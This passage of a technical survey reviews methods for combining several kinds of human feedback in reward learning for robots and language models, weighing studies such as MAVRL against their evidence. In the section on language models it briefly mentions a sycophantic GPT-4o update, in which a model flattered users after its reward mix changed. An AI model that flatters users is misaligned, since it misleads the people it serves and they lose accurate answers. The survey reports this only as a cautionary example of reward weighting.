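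Researchers can also check for dependence before they multiply. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) measured 3,589 corrections and found only weak correlations between when people intervened and where they grabbed the arm in the horizontal plane, so it treats timing and position as separate evidence. This check is sensible but doesn't prove independence, because a correlation coefficient can miss nonlinear relationships.

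### When the sources disagree

Multiplying likelihoods also goes wrong when one of them is misspecified. Suppose one source of feedback implies a penalty of 0 for crossing the rug and another implies a penalty of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both likelihoods are normal, their product is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The robot is then more confident than it would be with either source alone, even though its estimate is very unlikely according to both.

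Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that a robot should become less certain about the reward when its sources conflict. Their algorithm, multitask inverse reward design, takes two conflicting reward functions and returns a broader range of candidates. A very broad range is safe but gives the robot little guidance, and every method they compared had to trade safety against guidance. Their algorithm balanced the two well, but they tested it only in a toy environment.

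Most systems don't do the full multiplication, either because it is too slow or because they lack a likelihood for every type of feedback. There are four main designs.

### Combining in stages

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trains a policy to imitate human demonstrations. It then trains a reward model on both comparisons and demonstrations, and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy. In its experiments, the demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

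Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to set the robot's initial belief about the feature weights, then update it with each answer to a comparison. They trust demonstrations very little, setting the confidence parameter β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. The same data would produce the same belief in either order, but the order affects which comparisons the robot asks for.

In simulation, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. But a simulated robot arm learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' lower quality, which made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

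They also asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the second system did the task better and preferred to use it in future, but they didn't find it significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison, or about 11 minutes in total.

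The demonstration-only system sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the arm made no attempt to reach the goal. This is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations. But the study can't show whether the demonstration helped, because it didn't include a system taught with comparisons alone.

### Turning everything into comparisons

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, convert each human input into comparisons with similar trajectories that the person didn't choose. For a demonstration ξ, the software generates alternatives

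$$\hat\xi = \xi + M\lambda$$

where λ is random noise and M smooths it along the path. A neural network learns to give the demonstration a higher reward than each alternative, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A correction has to beat both the robot's original motion and small variations of the correction itself. Real comparisons need no conversion. The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three types.

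Converting all feedback into comparisons removes the need for a separate likelihood for each type, but the engineer still has to choose the weights. If the software generates 20 alternatives for a demonstration, that demonstration counts as much as 20 real comparisons, although the person made only one choice. Mehta and Losey gave the three types equal importance.

Conversion can also lose information. Standing still isn't a small variation of the path around the rug, so the demonstration would no longer count against C. A rating of "okay" is hard to convert at all, because it applies to only one trajectory.

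In simulations by Mehta and Losey, a robot arm learned better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than from six inputs of only one or two types. They then had 15 people teach a real arm, five for each of three tasks. Their method had lower regret than all three rival algorithms on one task and lower regret than two of them on the others. Participants rated it the best learner, but they didn't find it significantly easier to teach or significantly prefer giving several types of feedback. The rival algorithms differed from theirs in more than the feedback they used, so the evidence for mixing types comes mainly from the simulations.

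Another experiment tested what happens when the robot lacks a feature that people care about. Each of 500 simulated people cared about three features, and gave one demonstration and ten comparisons. When the robot had all three features, Bıyık and colleagues' method did better than Mehta and Losey's. When the robot had only two, Bıyık and colleagues' method got worse with each comparison, because it treated every answer as evidence about those two features. Mehta and Losey's network, which had no list of features, ended up with lower regret.

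Multiplying likelihoods over a fixed list of features has this weakness, but that isn't a reason to convert all feedback to comparisons. The advantage came from learning the reward with a neural network, which can also be trained using a separate likelihood for each type of feedback.

### Averaging separate reward models

An engineer can also train one reward model for each type of feedback and average their outputs. This is easy to build, but the models may use different scales. Suppose one model gives the path around the rug 2 and the crossing −1, while another gives them 20 and 40. The averages are 11 and 19.5, so the robot crosses the rug only because the second model's numbers are larger. Rescaling the outputs would fix this example, but it wouldn't help where one model was trained on no relevant feedback and its output is little more than a guess.

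*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* averaged six reward models, one for each feedback type, once with equal weights and once with more weight on models that seemed more certain. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single type. With Walker2d, a walking robot, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six. The paper calls the method a proof of concept and notes that its certainty estimates may be wrong.

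### One reward function with several likelihoods

Baur and colleagues instead train a single reward model on every type of feedback at once. They presented their method, multi-feedback amortized variational reward learning (MAVRL), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. MAVRL approximates the product of likelihoods with a neural network q. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean reward μ and a variance σ², which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A second network estimates Q, the total future reward, because the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops depend on it.

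Training maximises

$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_m} \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q} \big[\log P_m(y \mid R, Q)\big] - \lambda_{\text{KL}} \, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda_{\text{TD}} \, L_{\text{TD}}$$

The first term is higher when the reward function explains the feedback well. Here y is one piece of feedback and P_m is the likelihood for its type: Bradley–Terry for comparisons, the usual formula for demonstrations, ordered logit for ratings and the stop-time model for stops. The second term penalises beliefs far from the prior p, so the network's estimates stay uncertain where there is no evidence. The third term keeps the two networks consistent, since the reward for a move should equal Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′).

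Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of feedback of each type.
2. Compute μ and σ for every move in the batches, and draw a random reward for each move from that range.
3. Calculate how probable the feedback is under those rewards, using the likelihood for its type.
4. Add up the terms and adjust both networks to increase the total.

To add another type of feedback, an engineer only has to write its likelihood. The method only partly removes the need to set weights by hand, contrary to what Baur and colleagues say, because the assumed β for comparisons still determines how much they count. As printed, the objective also averages over the feedback of each type, so four demonstrations get as much weight as 256 comparisons. Bayes' rule would instead add up every piece. Their settings for one test included optional importance weighting, which may have corrected for this.

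### Is the gain more than extra feedback?

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In the main test, they used a fixed amount of each type of feedback, so a system that combined types received the sum of their amounts. In the grids, the system with all four types learned from 385 pieces of feedback, while the one with only comparisons had 64. In a second test, they gave every system the same total, 64 pieces or 256 for LunarLander, and searched for the best way to divide it among the types.

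The table shows average scores over ten runs. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100.

| Environment | Main test: best single type | Main test: best pair | Main test: all four | Equal total: best single type | Equal total: best pair | Equal total: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
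| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 105.6 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

In the main test, combining all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly best results in four of the six environments. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone did better than any combination.

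When the total amount of feedback is the same, most of the advantage of using all four types disappears. In one grid, all four together did about as well as the best single type, and in the other two they did worse. The gap in the sparse grid could be chance, but the gap in the trap grid is too large for that. The search was free to put nearly the whole budget into the best type, so the poor results for all four may partly be because it didn't find a good way to divide the budget. The best pair had the highest score in every grid, though choosing the best of six pairs after seeing the results makes pairs look somewhat better than they are. Acrobot and CartPole are too easy to show a difference.

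The evidence supports the claim that two well-chosen types of feedback can be much better than one. It does not support the stronger claim, which Baur and colleagues make in a plain-language summary for ICML, that combining types "reliably beat using any single type alone".

The evidence that joint training beats averaging is stronger. Averaging separately trained models scored 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander, well below MAVRL's scores with all four feedback types in the main test. The difference was smaller in the sparse grid, where averaging scored 94.1.

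### When one type is unreliable

Baur and colleagues also corrupted the feedback without changing the system's assumptions about it. For example, they generated almost random comparisons by setting β to 0.01, while the system assumed a β of 5. In the cliff and sparse grids, MAVRL kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. A system that learned from only one corrupted type kept as little as 10%.

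Corrupted demonstrations were much more harmful, leaving MAVRL with 38% of its performance in one grid and 50% in the other. Corrupting all four types at once was about as harmful. The grids had only one demonstration, so its errors couldn't average out as they can over 64 comparisons. The system also assumed a β of 10 when the true value was 0.1, so the bad demonstration outweighed hundreds of accurate pieces of other feedback. A lower assumed β for demonstrations, like the one Bıyık and colleagues used, might have limited the damage, but Baur and colleagues didn't test this.

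In these experiments, software used the true reward to generate each piece of feedback separately, so the independence assumption held by design. A bad day or a wet rug could affect several pieces of a real owner's feedback at once, and the experiments didn't test how well MAVRL works in that case.

### Combining feedback for language models

Developers usually train language models in stages. They fine-tune the model on written answers, then use comparisons, ratings or rubrics as the reward for reinforcement learning. When they use several rewards at once, they have to decide how to weight them. Changing the mix can weaken the main reward's influence, as OpenAI believes happened in its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The criteria within a rubric also need weights, which Gunjal and colleagues set by hand, leaving learned weights to future work.

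Several recent methods connect comparisons with rubrics:

- *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives about 60 candidate criteria from only 70 comparisons and sorts them under five headings. A language model then uses them to label new answers, and the researchers trained a small model on those labels with DPO.
- *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to predict which of two answers is better according to that rubric.
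- *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also derives rubrics from comparisons, but for models that generate images and other media. A fixed judge applies the rubric and gives a reward of 0 or 1.

These methods use little human feedback, but the labels they produce aren't independent evidence. If the 70 comparisons happen to favour long answers, the rubric may reward length, and every label made with it will repeat the mistake. An engineer who added these labels to a reward model trained on the original comparisons would also count the same judgements twice.

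Converting rubric scores into comparisons is simpler. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison can be derived from two answers' total rubric scores, but the scores can't be recovered from the comparison. Keeping the rubric scores therefore preserves more information than storing only the winner.

All these methods pass information from one type of feedback to the next. Misra and colleagues' work on edits comes closer to joint learning, because one of their methods treats each edit as both a demonstration and a comparison. But both signals come from the same edit, so they aren't independent.

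MAVRL could in principle do the same for written answers, ratings and comparisons from different people. It builds on the Bayesian method that Cai and colleagues scaled to language, but Baur and colleagues haven't tested MAVRL itself on language models. A carelessly written answer there could do as much damage as the corrupted demonstration did in the grids.
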